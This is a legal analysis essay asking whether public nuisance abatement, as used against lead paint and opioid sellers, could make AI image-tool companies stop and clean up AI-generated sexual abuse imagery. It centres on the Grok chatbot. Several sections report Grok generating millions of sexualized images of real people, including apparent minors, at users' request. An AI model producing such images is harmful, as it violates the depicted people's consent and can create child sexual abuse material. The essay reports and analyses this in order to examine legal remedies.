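# What lead paint and opioid abatement remedies could and could not do about AI-generated abuse imagery

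## Public nuisance, abatement and AI-generated abuse imagery

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public, such as the right to travel on a road or to breathe clean air. A government can sue whoever causes one. If it wins, the court can order the defendant to end the interference and remove its continuing effects, a remedy called abatement. The claim began in medieval England with obstructed highways. Since the 1980s, American states and cities have also brought it against companies whose products cause widespread harm, including makers of lead paint and sellers of opioids.

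AI has since produced a harm that spreads in a similar way. Cheap software can turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and people have used it on classmates, former partners and strangers. In November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, over a flood of such pictures. Both states sued under consumer protection statutes, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, and neither pleaded public nuisance.

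### From blocked roads to products

The earliest public nuisance cases date from the twelfth century, when the English Crown pursued people who had built on or fenced off the king's land and highways. Royal courts later extended the offense to fouled water, bad smells and spoiled food. Public nuisance was a crime, and a private person could not sue over a blocked road, since everyone else had lost the same thing. In the 1530s an English judge allowed an exception for anyone whose loss differed from the public's. His example was a rider who falls at night into a trench that someone else had dug across the highway.

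In American law, state attorneys general can generally sue over a public nuisance, as can cities and counties in many states. A private person can sue only if their injury differs in kind from everyone else's. The nuisance must interfere with a public right, and harming many people does not by itself make a right public. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners, gave the example of a polluted stream in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1979). Pollution that stops fifty landowners downstream from using the water invades fifty private rights, which does not by itself make it a public nuisance. It becomes one if it also kills the fish in water where anyone may fish.

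Public nuisance claims over products came late in the doctrine's history. School districts and cities brought them against asbestos makers in the 1980s, mostly without success. States used them, along with other claims, against tobacco companies in the 1990s, and cities used them against gun makers soon afterwards. Lead paint and opioid suits followed, and in August 2026 New Mexico won a public nuisance judgment against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The claim is attractive partly because a government sues once on behalf of the whole community, whereas in a mass tort many plaintiffs claim harm from the same product and each has to show what it did to them.

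Public nuisance claims were harder to apply to products, because a person who dug a trench could fill it in, but a paint maker has no control over the paint on somebody else's wall.

### Four remedies and one stream

Suppose a factory lets a solvent run into a stream outside a town. The solvent poisons a farmer's cattle and kills the fish. It also settles in the mud of the streambed and leaks out for years.

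Suppose a factory's pipe poisons a stream and kills a farmer's cattle. Damages pay for past loss, so the farmer recovers the value of the cattle. A civil penalty is a sum set by statute for each violation, perhaps $10,000 for every day of dumping, and it goes to the state whether or not anyone suffered a loss. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, such as an order to close the pipe. None of these removes the poisoned mud already in the streambed. Abatement requires the factory to dredge the mud, or to pay the town to dredge it and filter the water in the meantime. If a court makes the defendant pay for this work in advance, the money is called an abatement fund.

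The categories overlap, since an order to dredge is also an injunction, and a court can grant several remedies at once. But they can cost a defendant very different amounts, because damages depend on the losses that plaintiffs prove, penalties on the number of violations, and an abatement fund on the cost of work still to be done. The parties can also settle, and if the judge enters the settlement as a court order, it becomes a consent judgment, which the court can enforce.

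According to Rankin, Virginia's suit over Grok seeks $2,500 for each willful violation of the state's consumer protection act, an order against further violations, and the surrender of the companies' gains. None of these remedies would require anyone to spend the money on tracing copies of the images or helping the people in them.

### Who makes the images, and with what

AI-generated abuse imagery means sexual images or video of a real person made or altered with AI without that person's consent. If the person is a child, the term applies regardless of consent, and the imagery may also legally be child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

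Many people who make AI-generated abuse imagery know the victim. In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey took social media photographs of more than 30 girls at the school and ran them through an app that produces fake nudes, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American hotline for suspected child sexual exploitation, identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2024 and 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* says that in many of those cases the offender was somebody in the child's life with direct access to the child. Some strangers make a fake nude of a child who has refused to send a real one, then use it for blackmail. Others use AI to turn old abuse photographs into new scenes of the same victims.

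Law enforcement officials and other experts described to NBC News three ways offenders make AI-generated abuse images. Some find loopholes in a hosted model, an AI system such as Grok that runs on its provider's servers. The provider receives every request, so it can refuse one or change what the model will produce. Others use a nudify service, a website or app designed mainly to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. Its operator has much the same technical control but a business reason not to use it. The rest run a downloadable model, a set of files that anyone can copy to their own computer. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is the best-known image generator of this kind, and its developer cannot see or block what people do with their own copies.

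Most of the few teenagers who admitted making deepfake nudes in an earlier survey by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, had learned of the tools through app stores, search engines or social media, according to Thorn's *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*. Many nudify services therefore reach their customers through large companies with lawyers and known addresses.

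### The Grok episode

Grok has its own account on X. During the episode, users could ask that account to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. xAI, which makes Grok, owned X at the time and has since changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI).

According to Virginia's complaint, the company opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* reports that Copyleaks, a firm that detects AI-made content, believes the trend started when adult performers asked for sexual pictures of themselves and other users then tried the same requests on people who had not agreed. The pictures were already common before the peak. The research group AI Forensics collected about 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire, 81% of whom appeared to be women (*Grok Generating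 Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026).

On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, which Virginia argues merely made the abuse profitable. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. On 14 January (the date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*), X went further and said that nobody could prompt the account any longer for images of real people in revealing clothing.

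The restrictions largely worked on X. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The group also found that Grok's separate website and app could still make far more explicit pictures. SpaceXSI says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

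The best-known estimate of how many sexualized images Grok made comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online abuse. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI-assisted analysis, it classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It identified 101 as sexualized images of children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, this gives about three million sexualized images and 23,000 of apparent children in eleven days.

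Random sampling is a sound method, and sampling error hardly affects the larger figure. The smaller figure rests on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging how old people look adds more uncertainty. The definition is a bigger problem. CCDH counted images of a person in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. It did not require that the image show a real person or that the person had refused, so the total must include some performers' pictures of themselves. Many of the images would also fall outside a statute on nudity.

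Conger and colleagues made a narrower count. They ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, showed sexualized women. Their estimate is the safer minimum. Neither team could tell how many different people were in the pictures, which anyone running a fund for victims would need to know.

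Grok both made the pictures and had an account on the network that displayed them, which also complicates the main legal protection for internet companies. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, American courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a man uploads a fake nude of his former partner to a social network, she can usually sue him but not the network. The protection does not cover content that the service created or helped to develop, and it does not block federal criminal prosecutions. Lawyers disagree about whose content a picture is when a user requests it and the company's model generates it. Baldocchi explains that some plaintiffs try to avoid this dispute by calling Grok a defective product.

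### How common it is

The best recent American estimate is that 4% of teenagers have had a deepfake nude made of them. It comes from Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), which surveyed 657 people aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025. In the same survey, 2% said they had made a deepfake nude of somebody else, 7% said they had seen one of another minor, and 13% were not sure whether they had seen one. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so 4% would be more than 800,000.

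The 4% figure is rough because Thorn recruited the 657 teenagers from opt-in panels, through their parents, and about 26 of them said they had been victims. Boys were more likely than girls to say so (5% against 2%), although girls and women are most of the people shown in nearly every collection of the images. With so few answers, the difference between boys and girls may mean little. The survey also can't count victims who never find out.

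Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 teenagers in the same weeks and found that 8% had made AI sexual content (11% of boys and 4% of girls). This is higher than Thorn's 2% largely because the survey counted a wider range of content, including pictures of fictional characters and of the teenagers themselves. About 5% of the whole sample, or 11% of those who had seen such content, had seen some that depicted themselves, which is the survey's nearest equivalent to Thorn's 4%.

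A third survey, Steel's *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (2026), found a much higher rate, with 36% of 557 teenagers reporting that somebody had made a non-consensual image of them. The families who took part may have been unusual, because Steel gave parents the questions in advance and only 967 of the 9,098 who saw the form agreed. Two later and larger surveys found rates near 4 or 5%, so it would be unwise to base a claim for money on Steel's number.

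Hotline figures measure something else, namely what companies and the public notice and report. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some link to generative AI in 2025, a number that is easy to misread. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had detected possible CSAM in data for training AI models and supplied no usable information about offenders or victims, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The remaining 400,000 or so compare with 67,000 in 2024. In about half of them NCMEC could not tell how anyone had used AI. Some 182,000 involved people making, trying to make or possessing AI-generated CSAM, and NCMEC breaks these down further:

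| What the 2025 report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| A user uploading a file and typing a prompt to try to make it | more than 30,000 |
| A user applying AI to a CSAM file with no text prompt | more than 145,000 |

A report is neither an image nor a victim, and the count rises when companies look harder as well as when abuse grows.

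The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and has it removed, counts much more strictly. Its analysts look at each image and include it only if it would pass for a photograph. They confirmed 4,586 AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images they acted on, and 97% showed girls, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Including videos, the total was 8,029, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). IWF (2026) announced in October that it had found more such images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512, the second slightly below the annual figure. Children's own reports also rose. In the first half of 2026, a British service for under-18s took 420 reports of images that the child believed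 to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, though not every fake involves AI.

None of these hotline figures include adults. The evidence on adults comes from the Grok samples and records of individual websites. One forum for fake sexual videos, Mr. Deepfakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023 and closed in 2025.

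### A diffuse harm

The harm is diffuse in that no single act accounts for much of it. A great many people make the images, each with a request that takes seconds, and convicting one of them deals with only a few pictures. The victims are also scattered and usually have no connection with one another.

People share AI-generated abuse imagery largely out of public view. The ten perpetrators whom researchers interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* had all made and shared images, most commonly by direct message to the victim, to the victim's friends and family, or to the perpetrator's own friends. Teenagers told Common Sense Media that the usual channels were disappearing posts, private group chats and one-to-one messages. A platform that deletes a public post cannot delete copies that people have saved from chats.

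Copies of abuse images last for years. Over two decades, NCMEC has received images of one child's abuse, made long before generative AI, more than 1.4 million times. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent it in 2025 were unique. NCMEC says services take an average of 2.6 days to remove an image after it asks them to, and a single download in that time can start the circulation again.

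Grok resembled a factory polluting a stream in one respect, which is that a single company ran the tool. The company sharply cut the output on X within about two weeks, so a court order to stop the output could plausibly work against a hosted model. Such an order would not remove the pictures already in circulation, which people go on copying. A public nuisance claim also has to involve a public right. Each woman in a Grok picture has a grievance of her own, but a government would have to show that the public as a whole has lost something too.

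Can American governments use public nuisance law to make the companies behind AI image tools stop the harm from AI-generated abuse imagery and pay to clean it up, as they did with lead paint and opioid companies? How much of the harm would remain after a court ordered everything it could?

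## What governments had to prove in the lead paint and opioid cases

Each state has its own public nuisance law, so what a government must prove depends partly on where it sues. The Rhode Island Supreme Court gave the clearest statement of the requirements in *State v. Lead Industries, Ass'n, Inc* (Williams, Flaherty and colleagues, 2008). It required proof that the defendant unreasonably interfered with a public right, controlled the source of the harm when the harm occurred, and caused the harm. Some courts do not require control, or accept looser proof of causation. A government must also show that no statute displaces the claim, which happens when a legislature replaces a judge-made rule with its own.

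Governments lost every case in this table that a state's highest court decided. Their successes came from a mid-level California appeals court and from a federal appeals court that had to predict how West Virginia's judges would rule.

| Where and when | Product | Outcome | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, 2007 | Lead paint | Governments lost | No control; statutes displaced the claim |
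| Missouri, 2007 | Lead paint | City lost | No proof of whose paint was in which house |
| Rhode Island, 2008 | Lead paint | Jury verdict reversed | No public right; no control |
| California, 2017 | Lead paint | Governments largely won | Makers promoted the paint for interiors despite knowing the danger |
| Oklahoma, 2021 | Opioids | $465 million judgment reversed | No public right; no control |
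| Ohio, 2024 | Opioids | Counties lost | Product liability act displaced the claim |
| West Virginia (federal appeals court), 2025 | Opioids | Case revived | Opioid distribution can be a public nuisance |
| Maryland, 2026 | Opioids | County lost | No public right; heavy regulation |

The American Law Institute also opposed these suits in its 2020 *Restatement (Third)*, which called public nuisance an "inapt vehicle" for harm from products. It recommended product liability law or new legislation instead, as Booth (2026) noted in the Maryland ruling, *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland*.

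### A public right

Rhode Island sued eight former makers of lead pigment and their trade association in 1999. The first trial ended with a deadlocked jury. In February 2006, after a four-month second trial, a jury found NL Industries, Sherwin-Williams and Millennium liable for the "cumulative presence" of lead pigment in buildings across the state, the first verdict of its kind in the country. A former state health director testified that lead paint had poisoned at least 37,363 children there between 1993 and 2004. In 2008 the Rhode Island Supreme Court agreed that lead poisoning was a public health crisis but unanimously threw out the verdict, holding that the trial judge should have dismissed the case at the start. The reversal spared the companies an estimated bill of more than $2 billion, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's summary, *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association,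 Inc* (2008).

The justices reasoned that a public right is a right to something the whole public shares and cannot divide up, such as air, water or a public road. They considered a child's right not to be poisoned private, like the fifty landowners' right to use the stream. They also quoted the law professor Donald Gifford, who noted that children are usually exposed to lead paint in the privacy of their own homes.

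The California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in a suit that ten cities and counties brought against ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams. The trial judge had ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund, according to Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017), and the appeals court upheld most of the ruling. It treated housing as a community resource as essential as water or sewers, and found a public right to homes that do not poison children. The two courts agreed about what lead does to children but disagreed about whether housing is a shared resource like air and water, given that people own their homes separately but no community can do without them.

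The opioid rulings focus more on how far such a right would extend. When the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's suit against gun makers in 2004, it warned that a public right to be free from other people's misuse of lawful products would also let cities sue brewers over drunk drivers and phone makers over distracted ones. Oklahoma's Supreme Court made a similar argument in 2021, when it reversed the judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. Booth relied on both decisions in March 2026 and added fast food restaurants to the list of possible defendants.

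In the Maryland case, Anne Arundel County had sued pharmacies and the companies that manage prescription drug plans for insurers. The following month, the same court applied its ruling to wholesale distributors and vacated Baltimore's $152 million verdict against McKesson and AmerisourceBergen, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026). Andre Davis, a former federal judge and former chief lawyer for Baltimore, told The Daily Record (2026) that the rulings do not bar every such claim but will require "a very careful case-by-case analysis".

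Maryland Justice Killough agreed that the county should lose but thought his colleagues had gone too far. He proposed asking whether the right is of a public kind, which for him includes health and safety, and whether the harm reaches everyone who uses the shared resource. A blocked road stops every traveler, and dirty air reaches everyone who breathes it. Opioids harm only some of the people who take them, and most others feel the effects indirectly, through crowded hospitals or crime.

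West Virginia's rule is much easier to satisfy. In October 2025 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, revived a suit by the city of Huntington and Cabell County against three opioid distributors. It held that distributing a product can be a public nuisance in West Virginia if it "operates to hurt or inconvenience an indefinite number of persons", according to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Tort* (2025). The Fourth Circuit was predicting state law, after West Virginia's highest court declined in May 2025 to answer the question because the parties still disputed the facts, according to the law firm Dechert (2025).

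AI-generated abuse imagery does not fit the Rhode Island definition well. The *Restatement (Second)* gives the right not to be defamed as an example of a private right, and a girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her has suffered something close to defamation. Perpetrators mainly share the images by private message, so the harm, like that from lead paint in a nursery, occurs away from shared public places such as roads. The claim looks much stronger under the West Virginia test, because anyone who appears in an online photograph could become a target and nobody can list the victims in advance.

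A state could also argue that public schools and open social networks are shared resources everyone is entitled to use, and that the threat of a fake nude keeps girls and women away, much as a trench keeps riders off a highway. The Grok episode suits this argument best, since the chatbot posted its pictures where anyone on X could see them. The state would need evidence that women had stopped posting or left. Even then, Killough's second question would be a problem, because Grok undressed only some of the people on X, and the 4% of teenagers in Thorn's survey are many victims but far from the whole public. Still, New Mexico's judgment against Meta in August 2026 shows that one court has found a public right in a case about social media.

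### Unreasonable conduct

In Rhode Island, conduct that interferes with a public right is generally unreasonable if it also breaks the law. Lawful conduct can be unreasonable too if the interference is substantial and continues, but the government has to prove that it is unreasonable. Williams and colleagues cited a foul-smelling pig farm and a greenhouse that kept giving off smoke as examples.

The paint makers had sold a legal product, since the federal government did not ban lead paint for homes until 1978. California's courts held them responsible because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it endangered children. Selling the paint alone would not have been enough. According to Justia, the judges did not need a law against interior lead paint to call it a public nuisance.

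Proof of what a company knew generations ago has to come from old documents. At the Rhode Island trial, the state produced minutes of a December 1930 trade association meeting where board members discussed a newspaper report of children poisoned by chewing paint on toys and cradles. Critics think such evidence invites hindsight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Letter* to the California Supreme Court argued that makers had no duty to accept an uncertain theory just because later science gave it some support.

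Opioid sellers, unlike paint makers, could argue in their defense that government had licensed their conduct. Booth reasoned that Congress and Maryland's legislature had already decided that the usefulness of licensed dispensing outweighs its harm. She relied on a comment in the *Restatement (Second)* that conduct fully authorized by statute or regulation does not create nuisance liability.

No law authorizes a company to make fake nudes of people who have not consented, and sexual images of children are illegal. A nudify service would therefore have little defense on this element. Even Maryland's courts, among the strictest on public nuisance, have upheld an order against a house of prostitution, and a website that exists to make unlawful pictures is easier to compare with a brothel than with a paint factory. The Illinois concern about brewers and phone makers is also much weaker here, because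 the harm comes from using the service as its operator intended.

xAI would have a better answer, since most of what people do with Grok is lawful. A state would probably have to take California's route and show what the company knew and did. It could call Musk's bikini picture promotion, though the company could reply that he had consented to his own picture and that nobody advertised Grok for undressing strangers. The timing matters more. Restricting the tool within about two weeks is quick by the standards of the paint industry, but it may not look quick to a judge who hears how many pictures Grok made in the meantime.

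A company that has already stopped the conduct at issue can also argue that no nuisance remains. Maryland's highest court held in 1943 that one gambling conviction did not make a billiard hall a nuisance, because a nuisance has to continue. A state suing over Grok could answer that the changes on X left Grok's separate website and app able to make abuse images.

### Control of the thing that does the harm

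The control requirement defeated most of the paint suits. Williams and colleagues held that a defendant must have controlled the source of the harm when the damage occurred, and the paint makers had lost control of their pigment long before any child swallowed it. They tied this rule to the usual remedy for a public nuisance, which is to end it. A company that sold paint in 1940 cannot enter someone's house and strip the walls, and Rhode Island's legislature had already given that job to landlords and other property owners.

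New Jersey's highest court had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. Justice Hoens ruled against 26 towns and counties in *In Re Lead Paint Litigation*, describing public nuisance as conduct "performed in a location within the actor's control". Chief Justice Zazzali dissented, arguing that it was enough that the paint makers had helped to create the hazard, whether or not they still controlled it. California follows roughly his rule, which is largely why the paint makers lost there. Oklahoma's Supreme Court sided with New Jersey, holding that Johnson & Johnson had no control over its pills once they had passed through several levels of distribution.

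Much of this disagreement is about what abatement means. Defendants need access to the walls if they have to do the work themselves. If they can pay other people to do it, control at the time of the lawsuit matters much less, because a company can pay to strip walls it has never owned. The trial judge in the Huntington case had held that West Virginia law did not let him order the distributors to pay. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, asking how anyone could abate widespread harm without spending money, according to Claims Journal's *Opioid Distributors Can’t Shake $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025).

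A paint maker lost control of its paint when it sold the can, but the provider of a hosted model still controls the model while people use it. xAI could have refused any request to undress somebody, as its restrictions in January showed. This control is the biggest difference between the Grok case and the paint cases, and it helps the government even where its burden is as strict as in Rhode Island and New Jersey.

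The argument that the provider controls the nuisance weakens once somebody saves the picture. A court has to decide whether the harmful thing is the image generator or the image, and the parties will disagree. The provider controls the generator, but it controls the image only until the first download, and after that it is no better placed than a paint maker. Williams and colleagues said that a defendant need not control the nuisance at all times, as long as it did so when the damage occurred. That should cover the moment when Grok posted a picture. It may not cover a saved copy that turns up in a school group chat two years later, which looks like new damage from something outside the company's control. The developer of a downloadable model is in the paint makers' position from the day of release.

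### Causation, and the user who commits the crime

St. Louis sued paint makers to recover what it had spent dealing with lead paint in particular houses, but it could not show which company had made the paint in each house. The city argued that this did not matter because it was suing over an injury to public health. Missouri's Supreme Court disagreed in 2007 and required the city to identify the makers, as in any other suit over a product.

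The trial judge in Rhode Island excluded all evidence about individual buildings and asked the jury to consider the lead paint in the whole state together. He ruled that to hold a company liable, the state had to show only that the company's activities were a substantial factor in creating the nuisance. The state's Supreme Court reversed on other grounds, but it described a stricter test. Under that test, the harm must be one that would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and it must be likely enough that a reasonable person would have foreseen it.

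California kept the substantial-factor test. Under it, a contribution counts unless it is negligible or merely theoretical, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the judges had stretched "substantial" to include even a "very minor force". The test made it possible to sue over paint that nobody could trace. Each company also faced liability for the whole fund, because the makers gave the court no factual basis for dividing the cost, according to the California governments' *Brief in Opposition* (2018). The evidence that the companies promoted lead paint for interiors ended around 1950, so the appeals court excluded homes built after 1950 and sent the fund back for recalculation.

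In the opioid cases, a long chain of people stood between the defendants and the harm. A distributor sold to a pharmacy, which filled a doctor's prescription for a patient, who might then sell the pills. The distributors in Huntington shipped 81 million pills to the county over eight years, according to Newsday, and in July 2022 the trial judge ruled for them after hearing 70 witnesses. Claims Journal reported that the Fourth Circuit found he had not properly considered whether the distributors' own conduct had let many pharmacy orders avoid being flagged as suspicious. Such conduct would have removed one of the safeguards that could have interrupted the chain.

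It is still unclear how much the appeals ruling will help the plaintiffs. Back in the trial court, the distributors argued in January 2026 that the ruling had left all the judge's findings of fact in place, according to Mealey's *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (2026). Both sides then filed briefs accusing each other of misreading the decision, Mealey's reported in March. The ruling is the most favorable in opioid litigation in recent years, and it revived the case, but it has not yet produced a judgment.

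St. Louis's problem of identifying whose product caused the harm largely disappears with a hosted model. Grok posted its pictures from its own account, and its provider can keep records that no paint maker ever had. A fake nude that arrives by disappearing message is harder to trace, and a state suing over all such images within its borders would need something like California's test.

Those records could also help the company. The California paint makers were held jointly responsible for the whole bill because they could not show how to divide it. A company that could show how many images it made, and of whom, would have grounds to ask to pay only for those. Even if the count were in the millions, it might prefer that to joint responsibility for every nudify service in the state.

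The companies will probably argue that the user caused the harm. Someone who asks for a sexual picture of a classmate may be committing a crime, and Williams and colleagues said that a remote cause does not create liability if it only provides the occasion for somebody else's independent act. Gun makers and opioid sellers made similar arguments. The argument fits them better than it fits the provider of a hosted model, because a gun maker sells a gun and the crime happens later without the maker's help. With Grok, the user made a request and xAI's computers then made the picture. It was also foreseeable, at least after the first few days, that people would keep asking.

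The argument is stronger when the user forwards the picture to thirty people, because the provider has no part in that and the case looks more like the gun cases. A court would have to decide whether forwarding is a separate cause or something people predictably do with such pictures. The second view seems right, since every perpetrator interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* had shared the images.

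A user whom Grok refuses could still make the picture with a nudify service. The drop in revealing pictures on X after the January restrictions shows that the company's choices mattered there, but not how many users went elsewhere. A state might need evidence of that number under Rhode Island's test, but probably not under California's, because there several companies can each be a substantial factor in the same harm.

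### Statutes that displace the claim

A government with good arguments on every other element can still lose because of a statute. Ohio is the clearest example. In 2002 its Supreme Court let Cincinnati bring a public nuisance claim against gun makers. The legislature responded by amending the state's product liability act, first to abolish all product liability claims that rested only on judge-made law, and then to widen the definition of such claims. The wider definition "also includes" any public nuisance claim over the design, marketing or sale of a product.

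Lake and Trumbull counties sued the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart over opioids anyway. They argued that the act did not bar their suit because its original definition covered only claims for compensatory damages, and they wanted money to abate the nuisance. A federal trial judge agreed, and a jury found the pharmacies liable. The federal appeals court then asked the Ohio Supreme Court what the statute meant. Deters (2024), in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation*, wrote for the majority that "also" adds a new category to the old one. The limit to compensatory damages therefore does not apply to the new category, and the act abolishes public nuisance claims over products whatever relief the plaintiff wants. The court also rejected the counties' argument that pharmacies "dispense" drugs and do not sell them, holding that handing over a drug for a price is a sale.

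Justice Stewart, joined by one other justice, agreed with most of the majority's analysis but would have let the counties keep their claim. She thought a product liability claim still had to seek compensation, and these counties wanted money for future work. She pointed to Cuyahoga County, which had used its abatement money to build and fund treatment facilities, and wrote that nobody would say such programs were "compensating" the county. Court News Ohio's *Public Nuisance Lawsuits Cannot Be Pursued Against Pharmacies Selling Prescription Opioids* is the court's own summary of both positions. Stewart's distinction between damages and abatement is sound, and the Fourth Circuit gave it weight, but it failed in Ohio because of how the majority read two words in one statute.

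The New Jersey Supreme Court had reached a similar result in 2007. According to the dissent in *In re Lead Paint Litigation*, the majority held that the claims conflicted with two statutes, one on lead paint and one on product liability. Justice Hoens, who rejected the claims, recounted that a lower court had thought they fell within the product liability act's exception for environmental harm. Statutes and exceptions like these differ from state to state, so a government has to check them first.

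Whether such acts would stop a suit over AI-generated abuse imagery depends on whether an image generator is a product. Ohio's act defines a product as tangible personal property. Software that users reach through a website is hard to fit into that definition, so a claim over a hosted model might survive even in Ohio. But other plaintiffs are calling Grok a defective product to get around Section 230, as Baldocchi explains. A state that did the same might avoid Section 230, but the more convincingly it showed that Grok was a product, the more easily xAI could invoke a product liability act.

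Maryland's court had another reason not to extend public nuisance, based on opioid regulation as a whole rather than any single statute. Booth wrote that even if the county had shown a public right, she would have refused because the business was so heavily regulated. Federal quotas limit how many opioids companies can make. Distributors, pharmacies and doctors all need licenses, and regulators can inspect them, fine them or refer them for prosecution. She thought these agencies were better suited than judges and juries to decide whether a seller had broken the rules.

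Nothing comparable exists for AI image generators, which need no license. But in 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Most states have their own laws against sexual deepfakes. A defendant could argue that legislators have already dealt with the problem and left no room for a public nuisance claim. A government could use the same laws to show that the conduct is unlawful and therefore unreasonable. The government probably has the stronger argument, because the federal act covers publishing and removing images and does not regulate what a company's model may produce.

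## How courts size an abatement fund, and what the lead paint fund did

After winning on liability, the government must still prove what the clean-up will cost, and judges have calculated that cost in very different ways. In 2025, after a jury found two opioid distributors liable, Baltimore asked for $5.26 billion for its abatement plan, but the judge ordered $100.5 million.

### Why a judge can order money

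England once had two kinds of courts. Courts of law awarded damages, usually with a jury. Courts of equity, where a judge decided alone, ordered people to do something or to stop doing it. American states have mostly merged the two, but they still distinguish legal remedies from equitable ones, and abatement is equitable. Because court-ordered payments are normally damages, defendants tend to argue that an abatement fund is really a damages award.

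In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017), three paint makers argued that the abatement fund was really an award of damages. The California Court of Appeal disagreed. It said the trial judge could have ordered the companies to make the homes safe themselves, but they would have struggled to do the work and the court would have struggled to supervise it. Making them pay someone else in advance served the same purpose. The court cited a 1982 federal case over polluted water that threatened Atlantic City's supply, in which the judges said that making defendants pay for a study of the contamination would prevent harm rather than compensate for it.

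Abatement is an equitable remedy for a hazard that will go on causing harm, so a government cannot use an abatement fund to recover what it has already spent. San Luis Obispo County tried to recover $700,000 that a blockade had cost it by calling the money "costs of abatement", but a California court held in 1986 that these were damages. The lead paint order therefore barred payments to governments or homeowners for earlier work, and it gave nothing to children whom lead had already harmed.

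Because the fund was treated as equity, the paint makers also had no right to a jury. California's constitution preserves the right to a jury as it stood in 1850, so the appeals court read English nuisance cases going back to 1752. It found that judges who had wanted a jury were mostly deciding whether to forbid something that might prove harmless, such as steam engines for draining farmland. The court distinguished those cases from cleaning up an existing hazard.

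Some states let a government claim damages in the same suit as abatement. Baltimore's jury awarded $266 million for the city's past and future costs, which the judge said he would cut to about $52 million unless the city preferred a new trial on damages. He then decided the abatement claim himself, according to the Circuit Court for Baltimore City's *Memorandum Opinion on Abatement Remedy* (2025). Because some of the damages covered future costs, the city's own economist took $25.5 million off the abatement plan so that the companies would not pay twice for the same work.

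### The California fund, from $1.15 billion to $305 million

The local figures in the appeal ruling add up to about 4.6 million homes built before roughly 1980 in the ten cities and counties that sued the paint makers. In 2014, the trial judge ordered the three companies to pay $1.15 billion within 60 days, or about $250 for each of those homes.

Leaving most of the lead paint in place kept the price down. The fund would pay for inspections, education, and work on the most dangerous surfaces. Contractors would replace painted windows and doors, because opening and closing them grinds the paint into dust. On walls they would only stabilize the paint, and they would fix water leaks that could make it peel. A defense expert still called the cost estimates unrealistically low. The program was to last four years from full payment, and any leftover money would go back to the companies.

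The appeals court excluded homes built after 1950, which left about 1.5 million, a third of the original number. The recalculated cost would have fallen by less than two-thirds, since the oldest homes are the most likely to have hazards. The court also told the trial judge to hold a hearing on who should run the fund. He had chosen a branch of the state health department without evidence that it had agreed or was neutral, and the cities and counties could not run it because they were parties to the case.

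California's Supreme Court refused to hear the case in February 2018, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. In July 2019 the companies settled for $305 million, about a quarter of the original order. The governments said they settled so they could start work without further delay and face no more litigation, according to the County of Santa Clara's *California Counties and Cities Announce Groundbreaking $305 Million Settlement*. Schneyer reported for Reuters that the companies admitted no wrongdoing and could pay over six years, starting with $75 million. The governments agreed to divide the money by the number of homes with lead paint in each area, according to KHSU's *California Counties to Get Share of $305 Million Lead Paint Settlement* (2019).

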